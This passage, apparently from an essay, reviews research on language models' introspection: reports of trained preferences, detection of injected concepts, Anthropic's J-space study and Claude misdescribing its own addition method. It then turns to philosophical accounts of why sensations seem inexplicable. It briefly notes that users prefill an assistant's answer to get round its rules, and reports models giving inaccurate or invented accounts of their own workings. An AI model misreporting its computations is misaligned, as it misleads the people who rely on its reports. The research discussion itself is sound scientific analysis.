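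Models have more difficulty reporting what drives their choices. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky decisions and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no example had used such a description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detailed reports. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Each character chose the option with the higher weighted total.

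Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating how heavily the character weighted each attribute. They then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best explained them. The calculated weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. Finally, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They did this in separate conversations, so the models could not infer the weights from their earlier choices.

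The table gives the correlation between the weights that the models reported and the weights that fitted the choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had taught, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
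| Preferences nobody had taught, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The practice consisted of only 50 examples of correct reports, covering half the characters, and Plunkett and colleagues tested the models on the other half. The practice also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply for themselves, such as what Jean Valjean would look for in a breakfast cereal. Afterwards, the models' reports were nearly as accurate as the best results that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing how they weigh options, though other studies have found people less accurate.

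Their reports still contain little information. If the reported and actual weights both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of r corresponds to

−½ log₂(1 − r²)

bits per weight. That is about 0.25 bits when r is 0.54 and 0.57 bits when it is 0.74, or between one and three bits for all five weights together. Stating five weights correctly to the nearest ten would take about 22 bits. The models give exact-looking numbers, but what they know about their weights is closer to "matters a lot" or "counts against". The eight unreliable sensors in the earlier example gave the computer the same kind of self-knowledge.

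Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Teaching a model to act on a preference may also have taught it to describe itself as having that preference, so that it recalls a stored fact when asked. This possibility matters for deciding whether the reports are introspection, which concerns current states, but it matters less for the resource argument, because stored facts about an agent's own preferences are part of its self-model however it acquired them.

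### Noticing an inserted concept

To test whether a model can report what is going on inside it at a given moment, an experimenter has to know the right answer. The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey arranged this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a concept into the activations himself. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "ocean", and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
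2. Do the same with many other words and subtract the average. The numbers left over represent roughly what is special about "ocean".
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While it processes the question and writes its answer, add the numbers for "ocean" to its activations, multiplied by a chosen strength.

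A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to notice something, identified the concept, and made the claim before the word for the concept appeared in its answer. Without the last condition, the model could have based its claim on reading that word in its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, performed best. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the released models falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. To check whether injections simply make a model more inclined to agree, Lindsey also injected concepts while it answered unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes any more often.

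The model often failed to notice weak injections of a concept, and strong ones overwhelmed it, so that it might, for example, describe dust as if it could see some. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept was clearly affecting its words, but the model did not report it. Arbitrary patterns of activation were harder to notice than concepts. Opus 4.1 detected them in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much stronger.

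If the unsuccessful answers carry no information about the concept, a 20% success rate with 50 possible words gives 0.2 × log₂ 50, or about 1.1 bits per trial. A single layer of a large model contains thousands of numbers, so this is a very coarse view of the layer. The experiment is also artificial. Nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary training, so it had no chance to learn to detect them.

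Lindsey's other experiment with injected concepts is closer to a problem that assistants face. Users can write part of an assistant's answer and let it continue, a common way to get round its rules. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. But when he also added the "bread" concept to the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own, sometimes inventing a reason for it. Adding the concept after the answer had no such effect.

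The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations to find out what it had intended to say. This fits the second premise well, because the model has some access to information that is useful to it. A model that can tell its own words from words someone else inserted is harder to manipulate. The invented reasons resemble those of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings without mentioning the stockings' position.

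### What the models are noticing

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Lindsey's models had privileged access, since nothing in the text the models received revealed the injection. But they doubt that the models recognized the injection as interference. Because every injection put the model in an unusual state, a model that could detect only that something was odd would give the same answers as one that could tell that somebody had interfered with its activations.

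To separate these, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations, so they tested models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they also classified the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers offered a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the text, Llama did about as well as chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Google's Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result and then failed in the same way.

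According to Singh and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald made a similar argument in 2026, that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept. Together these results suggest that models have a general alarm, like a warning light that comes on for any fault in a car. Such an alarm is a coarse self-model, which is what the resource argument predicts, but this doesn't mean that limited resources made it coarse. A model that has never had to tell tampering with its activations from strange instructions has had no reason to learn the difference, and Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach it.

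Singh and colleagues are more critical of a group of experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could do this after seeing examples, and took this as evidence that models monitor their activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, using only the model's earliest representation of the words, before any layer had processed them. When they trained a new set of labels on shuffled data, so that the labels no longer corresponded to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always guessing the more common label. The models had probably learned something about the texts rather than about their own activations.

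Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how strongly their own factual knowledge would compete with a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome." A classifier given only the names "France" and "Rome" matched or beat the models, so the models' accuracy may not reflect self-knowledge. The classifier may have relied on how common each name is, since models know more about common names.

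Singh and colleagues also require that a report come from a representation about another representation, so accurate reporting is not enough by itself. They compare this to computer programs, which all use values in memory, although only some can obtain a description of those values and act on it. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could be reliable, but it would not monitor anything in this sense. Lindsey also requires that a model register its state internally before reporting it, and concedes that he has only indirect evidence that models do so.

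This demand is reasonable for anyone who wants to know whether models introspect as people are supposed to, but it is too strict for the resource argument. The threshold rule is a self-model because it uses information about the system to describe the system, and it needs very few resources. Singh and colleagues argue only that existing tests cannot establish that models introspect, and they think researchers will eventually have to examine the internal mechanism as well as the answers.

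### Which internal states can become words

A study that Anthropic published in July 2026 looks directly at which of a model's internal states are available for it to talk about. The full account is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand varied texts. If J is the table of these average effects and h is the list of activations at that layer, then

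word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the model's usual way of turning its final activations into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the ones that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because it separates a general readiness to mention a concept from whatever the activations happen to do in one sentence. The researchers call the collection of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of effects like J.

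Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "soccer" ranked first among the patterns in its J-space. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with one for rugby, Claude named rugby. These patterns also take part in reasoning that Claude does not write down. When Claude was given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, its J-space contained "spider", and replacing that pattern with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

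At any moment the J-space contains only a few dozen concepts, which make up under 10% of the network's activity. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But it lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps, and became worse than a much smaller model at summarising and writing rhymes.

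One of their tests shows that a model can use information without being able to report it. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude chose Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The information that the passage was Spanish was still in the network and guiding the writing. The walker's balance circuits are a similar case.

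The energy figures for the brain suggested this same arrangement of detailed processing in many places and a small shared summary. Saving on long wiring cannot be the reason for it in Claude, but there may be a different shortage. Each layer passes on a fixed quantity of numbers, and many parts of the network must be able to read the shared patterns without confusing them. Anthropic reports that, in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to these patterns as to ordinary ones. Holding many more concepts in that form at once might cause interference. The researchers did not test whether a larger J-space would make the model worse, so this remains a guess.

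The study is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it may look. The researchers searched for patterns tied to single words, and they acknowledge that many important concepts take more than one token to express, so the J-space probably leaves out some of what a model can report. Most of the examples concern the subject Claude is working on, such as spiders or Spanish, and a model could know it is thinking about spiders without knowing how it came to think about them. A few patterns do seem to concern Claude's own performance. When the researchers told it not to think about something and the concept appeared anyway, words such as "damn" and "failure" often appeared too. Anthropic suggests that Claude may be recognising its own lapse, but people also use such words when they write about failing to suppress a thought, so the pattern could come from human text.

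### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

The clearest case of a model misdescribing a computation comes from a tracing method that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic used it to follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum, while the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first route narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5.

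When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This account is wrong, and a correct one, such as "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately", would have been just as short. Limited resources could explain why Claude did not know how it added, but not why it gave a wrong explanation.

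Claude's wrong account of how it adds most likely comes from human text. During training, Claude learned to add by predicting the right sums, and learned to explain addition by predicting explanations that people had written. Ordinary training never compares those explanations with the method Claude uses. A more charitable explanation is that Claude describes the schoolbook method because it is the most helpful reply, since a person who asks an assistant how it did a sum usually wants a method they can follow. If that were the only reason, Claude should give a different account when asked specifically about its internal processing, but it would still need some access to that processing to get the account right.

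Researchers have begun to train models to explain their own computations. In late 2025 Belinda Li and colleagues used interpretability tools to answer questions about a model's internal workings, such as what an internal feature stands for, how altering certain activations would change the output, and which words in the prompt influenced the answer. They fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of such explanations. The models then explained cases they had not seen, with moderate success, and generally explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. This is evidence that models have privileged access to their own mechanisms, the subject on which untrained models' reports are worst. However, the tools that supplied the training answers are imperfect, which limits how accurate the reports can be.

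Training a model to report on itself can also change what it reports on. In the Anthropic study, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations nobody interrupted, and removing the corresponding patterns from its J-space largely undid the improvement. So a model that reports on itself more accurately after training may have learned about itself, or may have come to resemble its reports. The self-predicting networks that became simpler may also have come to resemble their reports. Experimenters who train self-reports therefore have to measure the behaviour or mechanism again afterwards.

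### Cost, missing practice or copying

Language models report their preferences roughly, detect a concept inserted into their activations some of the time, and can describe their arithmetic as following a method they did not use. Limited resources, lack of practice at self-report, and imitation of human text could each partly explain these limits.

The evidence that lack of practice limits self-reports is strongest where models describe their preferences. Fifty examples raised the correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.75 for characters that the examples did not mention, so the models must already have had information about those characters' weights that they were failing to report. GPT-4o mini also did as well as GPT-4o. If capacity had been the limit, the larger model should have done better, at least in reports of this kind. Lindsey's results are partly consistent with this. Models trained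 only to predict text raised so many false alarms that their detections were uninformative. Later training as assistants seems to bring out some ability to introspect, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

Copying what people write best explains the poem and the addition, in which a model gave a fluent account that fits a person better than a machine. Models may copy partly because they lack practice, since a model with no feedback on its self-descriptions has little to draw on except what people write. Feedback could teach it to stop relying on that.

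Limited resources are a good explanation for why models cannot predict features of a long story without writing it, and they may also explain why the J-space is small. They are a poor explanation for mistakes that a little training removes.

Researchers could separate the effects of training text, reward and network size by training small language models from scratch on addition and varying the three independently. Some networks would also see text that describes carrying, some would see text that describes an unusual method, and some would see no explanation of addition. Half of the networks would get a reward for describing their own method correctly, which the researchers would check by tracing the computation or disabling parts of it. The networks would come in several sizes.

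| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Copying | Without the reward, reports follow whichever method the text describes, whatever the network does |
| Lack of practice | The reward makes reports accurate in networks of every size, with little effect on addition |
| Limited resources | The reward makes small networks worse at addition, and more so the more detail it demands |

The researchers would need to ask for several levels of detail, such as which of two methods a network used, the order of its steps, and which neurons took part. If the resource argument is right, the loss in addition should rise with each level, and the size a network needs to report at a given level without adding less accurately would directly measure the capacity that level requires. They would also have to test the reports on sums that the networks had not explained before, because a network can memorise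 a correct description without being able to tell when it has switched to another method.

A less ambitious test could extend the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. Their characters weighed five attributes, but an experimenter could use ten or fifty, or make the weight on one attribute depend on the value of another. If practice keeps bringing the correlation between reported and actual weights back to about 0.75, limited resources do not explain the remaining errors in the reports. If the reports get worse while the choices still follow the weights, the models can use more information about their own preferences than they can report, and the experimenter could check whether the gap is smaller in larger models.

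## Whether a simplified self-model must make sensations seem inexplicable

The argument from limited resources can explain why people do not know how their sensations arise. Many writers also use it to explain why sensations seem to be something no physical mechanism could produce, but that requires a further step. Most people don't know how their kidneys work, yet kidneys don't seem to them impossible to explain physically. By the same reasoning, someone with toothache whose self-model leaves out the neurons should conclude only that they don't know what produces the pain.

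### The headless woman

In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong compared this step to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head. As Chalmers reports the analogy, the spectators don't see a head and come to think they see that she doesn't have one. Armstrong thought that people who look inward similarly don't observe that consciousness is a brain process, and come to think they observe that it isn't one.

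This move starts from what Chalmers calls introspective opacity, people's inability to introspect the physical mechanisms behind their mental states. He finds a forerunner in Thomas Hobbes, who complained in 1655 that some metaphysicians concluded that thinking needs no body merely because they could consider thinking without considering the body.

Chalmers objects that failing to perceive something as physical does not automatically make it seem non-physical. In a crowd, one person's head often hides another's, yet nobody sees a headless body. Similarly, he does not know the inner workings of his computer, but they do not seem non-physical to him. The headless woman stage trick works because a black cloth hides her head against a black background, so the audience seems to see empty space above her shoulders. An explanation of why consciousness seems non-physical would have to identify what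 plays the role of the black background in introspection. Limited resources do not supply this, because they explain why a self-model would leave information out, and missing information, like a hidden head in a crowd, need not seem like an absence.

### Simple qualities and simple relations

Chalmers discusses two proposals that could fill this gap, both based on efficiency. In each, the self-model has something simple in place of a description of the mechanism.

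The first, which he credits to Derk Pereboom and others, starts from colour. A surface reflects a different share of the light at each wavelength, and the visual system has little information about this property. But an animal still needs to tell which things are alike, for instance to pick ripe fruit. It could store the similarity of every pair of surfaces, but 100 surfaces make 4,950 pairs. If it instead gives each surface a position on three scales (red to green, blue to yellow, and brightness), it needs only 300 numbers and can work out any similarity from them.

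People experience these positions as colours. A surface's position depends on the wavelengths it reflects, but the scales don't represent wavelengths, and the visual system keeps them separate from its representation of physical features such as size and place. Colours therefore seem to be simple qualities spread over surfaces, although many philosophers think that nothing really has such qualities. Richard Hall called them dummy properties, which perception introduces to make its work easier. Introspection may do the same. It has to register that today's headache is more like yesterday's than like an itch, but it has no access to the neurons, so it marks each state with a simple quality. Because this quality has no place on any physical scale, it seems impossible to reduce to anything physical.

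The first proposal works best if experiences seem to have simple qualities of their own, which Chalmers says most philosophers now doubt. When someone looks at a leaf, the green seems to belong to the leaf, and the experience seems to be an awareness of that green. The second proposal fits this description better. Seeing a red square involves a long causal process from the square through the eye to many parts of the brain. Chalmers's imaginary robot has little need to model all of this, so its self-model might contain a single unanalysed relation, "seeing", between itself and the square. Seeing would then seem simple and direct to the robot.

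Both proposals improve on Armstrong's analogy, because they give the introspecting person something to find. When people compare an apparently simple quality with a description of millions of neurons, they do not seem to be the same thing. But a simple label need not seem non-physical. A clerk who knows a customer only by a number does not conclude that the customer has no body. The clerk knows that the number is a label, whereas people take colours and pains to be just what they seem. To make sensations seem non-physical, a self-model would have to present its labels as real features of the states it describes. Limited resources could also help explain this, because recording that a label is only a label would rarely change what the person does.

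### Graziano's reply

Chalmers thinks the second proposal resembles Graziano's attention schema, which represents the complicated process of attention as a simple relation, awareness. But he complains that Graziano says little about why the schema should make awareness seem ethereal.

Graziano (2019), in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, answers by imagining a textbook account of attention stripped of everything the brain has no use for. The remaining account describes something inside the person that can take hold of an apple, or of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and make it vivid and available for action and memory. It has a rough location inside the body but no weight, texture or other physical attribute, and Graziano likens it to a ghost.

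Graziano also takes up a question from Kammerer, which is another form of the crowd objection. The schema contains no information about what attention is made of, and it doesn't represent attention as nonphysical. Why, then, don't people think of consciousness as having a weight and size they have yet to learn? Graziano compares this with a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the touch includes its place, pressure and duration, but no information about taste, not even that taste is absent. Yet nobody supposes that the touch has a flavour still to be discovered. People treat taste as irrelevant to touch, and Graziano thinks they treat physical attributes as irrelevant to consciousness in the same way.

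The comparison explains why it sounds odd to ask what an experience weighs. It does less to explain the conviction that no physical process could produce an experience. Asking what a waltz weighs is just as odd, but nobody doubts that a waltz consists of bodies moving.

Graziano better explains why the conviction survives argument. A girl who plays at being a puppy knows she isn't one, because her eyesight, her memories and her model of her own body all contradict the game. If someone could rewrite all three, she would believe she was a puppy, and a clever argument to the contrary would leave her torn between what she had worked out and what seemed obvious. Graziano thinks people who accept his theory are in the same position, because models they cannot alter keep producing an impression that conflicts with what they have learned about themselves.

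### Schwarz's argument from belief updating

Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, gives a more detailed reason why an efficient mind would contain such simple labels. He begins with the problem of learning from the senses when the same stimulus can have several causes.

Suppose an animal sees a curved shape in the grass. To use invented numbers, a snake there would produce this stimulus 90% of the time, a bent stick would produce it 60% of the time, and nothing else would produce it at all. In unfamiliar grass, the animal thinks there is a 2% chance of a snake and a 1% chance of a stick. Once it receives the stimulus, its confidence that there is a snake should be

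(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.6) = 0.75

A second animal left a stick there itself, so it starts out 90% confident that there is a stick and 0.1% confident that there is a snake. The same stimulus should raise its confidence that there is a snake to only about 0.2%.

To reason like this, the animals need an entry for the stimulus itself, separate from those for snakes and sticks. Schwarz calls this a sensor variable and notes that it is the standard solution in artificial intelligence. Both animals become certain of the stimulus and differ only in what they infer from it.

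The entry could in principle describe the stimulus physically, as a pattern of chemical activity in the eye. Schwarz argues that this would be highly inefficient, and that simpler animals could not represent the chemistry. The entry only needs to take the same value whenever the same stimulus occurs. An animal could not tell from that value alone whether its receptors were releasing a particular chemical.

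There are also too many possible stimuli for any brain to store what each one implies about the world. An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, has 10 to the power of a million possible patterns of activity. Schwarz therefore expects the brain to first compress the signal into features such as edges, shapes and colours, and then set the sensor variables according to those features. He also suggests that the brain reuses these features to describe outside objects, because this lets it move quickly from a perception to a belief about what is there.

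Schwarz thinks it would be no surprise if an agent of this kind, once it could talk and theorise, became puzzled about its own experience. Each perception would make it certain of something that did not seem to follow from any physical fact. It could consistently imagine every physical fact about another agent while leaving open what that agent's sensor variables were doing, and might conclude that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat. But Schwarz does not think the agent must become a dualist, someone who believes the mind is not physical. It might work out why it was built this way and argue against believing in an extra dimension of reality.

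Limited resources play a larger role in Schwarz's account than in the headless woman case, since they help explain why the entries are uninformative about their physical basis. His account also explains why the agent feels certain of them. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have tried a related idea in a small program built around a theorem prover, software that derives logical consequences. According to an early draft of Chalmers's article, the program's reports resembled human reports about experience in some respects, though the program is very simple.

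### Why beliefs seem less mysterious

People also introspect their beliefs coarsely. Someone can know that they believe Canberra is in Australia without knowing which neurons are involved or when they formed the belief. They know it directly, with no evidence to offer, and their self-model presumably represents believing as a simple relation. Yet hardly anyone finds it baffling that a physical system could have such a belief. Chalmers raises this objection, that a coarse self-model alone doesn't make a state seem inexplicable, against one proposal after another.

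The objection is especially awkward for the resource argument because pains and beliefs are both coarsely represented, but only pains seem inexplicable. Something other than coarseness must explain the difference.

Chalmers considers several possible reasons why experiences seem more puzzling than beliefs. One is that a belief relates a person to a structured content, such as that the cat is on the mat, which a mind can represent without inventing new qualities. Another is that perception combines a simple relation with simple qualities, while belief has only the relation. The most promising, he thinks, is that people feel acquainted with their experiences. Experiences, unlike beliefs, seem to be directly present to them and to reveal their whole nature.

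Schwarz's account suggests a different answer. A mind needs sensor variables for sensory input because it has to update its beliefs in response, but it needs none for the beliefs themselves. This design requirement draws the line between sensations and beliefs in roughly the right place. Moods and daydreams are harder to place, because they feel like something but are not obviously inputs in the way that a sight or a burn is.

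### Why people give up colours more easily than pains

Many people who learn some physics accept that colours, as they appear, are not really on the surfaces of things, but hardly anyone can accept that their pains are not really there. If introspection attributes dummy properties to mental states just as vision does to surfaces, people should find the two beliefs equally easy to give up. Chalmers calls this the resistance problem, drawing on an objection by Kammerer.

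In *The meta-problem of consciousness and the evidential approach*, Kammerer compares his experiences with other things he knows directly about himself. He knows that his name is François, but he can imagine that he is dreaming and is really called Jean-Pierre. He knows that he hopes nobody will wish him a happy birthday, but he might be hiding from himself how much he longs for it. But he cannot see how it could appear to him that he was having an experience of red if he were not. He thinks that saying people feel acquainted with their experiences describes this difference without explaining it.

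His explanation starts from the idea that a capable agent gains from representing what evidence it and others have, as well as what they believe, because it can then share evidence and predict what others will conclude. Evidence from the senses is special in that it stays the same whatever the agent believes. A stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight.

The agent then needs some way to represent what supports its belief that it has such evidence. Kammerer considers four possibilities:

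1. Other beliefs support it. The agent would then hold that its evidence does not depend on its beliefs, while its reason for accepting that it has the evidence does depend on them. Its view of its own situation would be unstable.
2. Nothing supports it, which leads to the same instability.
3. A further sensory state supports it. That state would need another to support it, and so on, in an endless or circular chain that would be uselessly cumbersome.
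4. The sensory state itself supports it.

The fourth is the simplest, and Kammerer expects evolution to have favoured it. He speculates that the human brain follows a crude rule, treating a sensory state as evidence for whatever it resembles more closely than the person's other possible sensory states do. A state of seeming to see red counts as evidence for something red because the brain treats the two as alike. It also counts as evidence for itself, since nothing resembles it more closely. The state can occur when nothing red is there, but the evidence for the state can't mislead, because on this rule only a state of that very kind could provide it. As a result, it seems to the person that an experience can never merely appear to be there.

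Kammerer appeals to efficiency twice, to rule out the endless chain and to favor a simple rule that uses representations the brain already has. He allows that a sophisticated agent could be built differently, though perhaps not efficiently. Nobody has shown that human brains follow the rule. If they do, experiences seem undeniable because of how people represent evidence, and an agent with a coarse self-model but without this rule could be quite willing to believe that pains are illusions.

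### How widespread the puzzlement is

If a simplified self-model had to make sensations seem inexplicable, everyone with an ordinary human brain should find them inexplicable. *No Problem* (2019) challenges the assumption that people generally think there is a problem of consciousness, and adds a cross-cultural study to earlier evidence against it. In a 2010 study, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They concluded that most people have no single category that covers both seeing red and feeling pain.

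Chalmers replies that the word "see" can describe what a system does as well as what it experiences, so he would expect this result. He cites Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, who found that people rate phenomena tied to subjective experience as relatively hard for science to explain. He grants that the intuitions are not universal, at least once people reflect. In a survey of professional philosophers, 56% favoured the view that the mind is physical and 27% rejected it. Some of the 56% may share the puzzlement but think other reasons outweigh it, and we cannot tell how many from a poll of considered opinions.

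### Something real or nothing at all

Even if one of these accounts is right about why sensations seem inexplicable, it doesn't settle whether the self-model describes something that exists. Graziano gives two examples of inaccurate models. The visual system's model of white light simplifies something real. After an amputation, many people feel a phantom limb because their brain still has a model of the missing arm. That model was just as simplified before the operation, so we can't infer from its simplicity whether the arm exists.

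Realists think that consciousness exists and that a self-model represents it more or less crudely. Strong illusionists think the self-model describes something that does not exist. Weak illusionists think consciousness exists but lacks some of the features it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Graziano's view is closest to weak illusionism. He calls the brain's models caricatures and is reluctant to use the word "illusion", because he thinks the caricature depicts a real physical process, attention.

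Illusionists can try to use the resource argument to support their view. If limited resources explain why people believe in inexplicable inner qualities, and the explanation doesn't refer to those qualities, then people would apparently believe in them whether or not they existed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the belief were also true. In his draft, Chalmers gives two versions of this reasoning, one about whether people's beliefs about consciousness are justified and one about luck, and takes both seriously.

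Chalmers's main reply uses the example of a table. A physicist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing particles and light, without mentioning a table, and the table would still be among the causes of the belief. Consciousness could likewise be among the causes that the explanation describes in other terms. Realists who think that consciousness accompanies brain processes without affecting them cannot give this reply and have more trouble with the coincidence. Mørch's *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* defends a realist view on which experiences are by nature powers to cause things. Chalmers thinks this view may help, but he admits that no realist reply is yet fully satisfactory.

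Chalmers argues that strong illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and nobody would if it were true. Illusionists can reply that their theory predicts Chalmers will find this obvious. Chalmers agrees, but says that his evidence is the pain itself, not his conviction about it. Neither side has a reason to change its view, and facts about how much energy or tissue a self-model uses would not give them one.

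Schwarz imagines Bob, a purely physical being who burns his fingers and says the sentence that his community uses when sensor variables take the relevant value. Schwarz would call the sentence true, because Bob is in the state in which speakers of his language use it. But in a strict philosophical sense it may be neither true nor false, since it does not describe the physical world as being one way rather than another. On Schwarz's view, the non-physical appearance is an illusion, but people who say they are in pain are not making a mistake.

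White argues that explanations of what people say about consciousness will not settle the matter, because defenders of each main position can give one. They can all use the resource argument too. A dualist can hold that the brain saves resources by representing non-physical experiences crudely, someone who identifies experiences with brain processes can hold that it represents those processes crudely, and a strong illusionist can hold that the brain's labels for experiences refer to nothing. All three could accept the same figures for the resources a detailed self-model would need. In the case of a phantom limb, anyone can look to see whether the arm is there, but the parties disagree about what would count as a similar check for consciousness.
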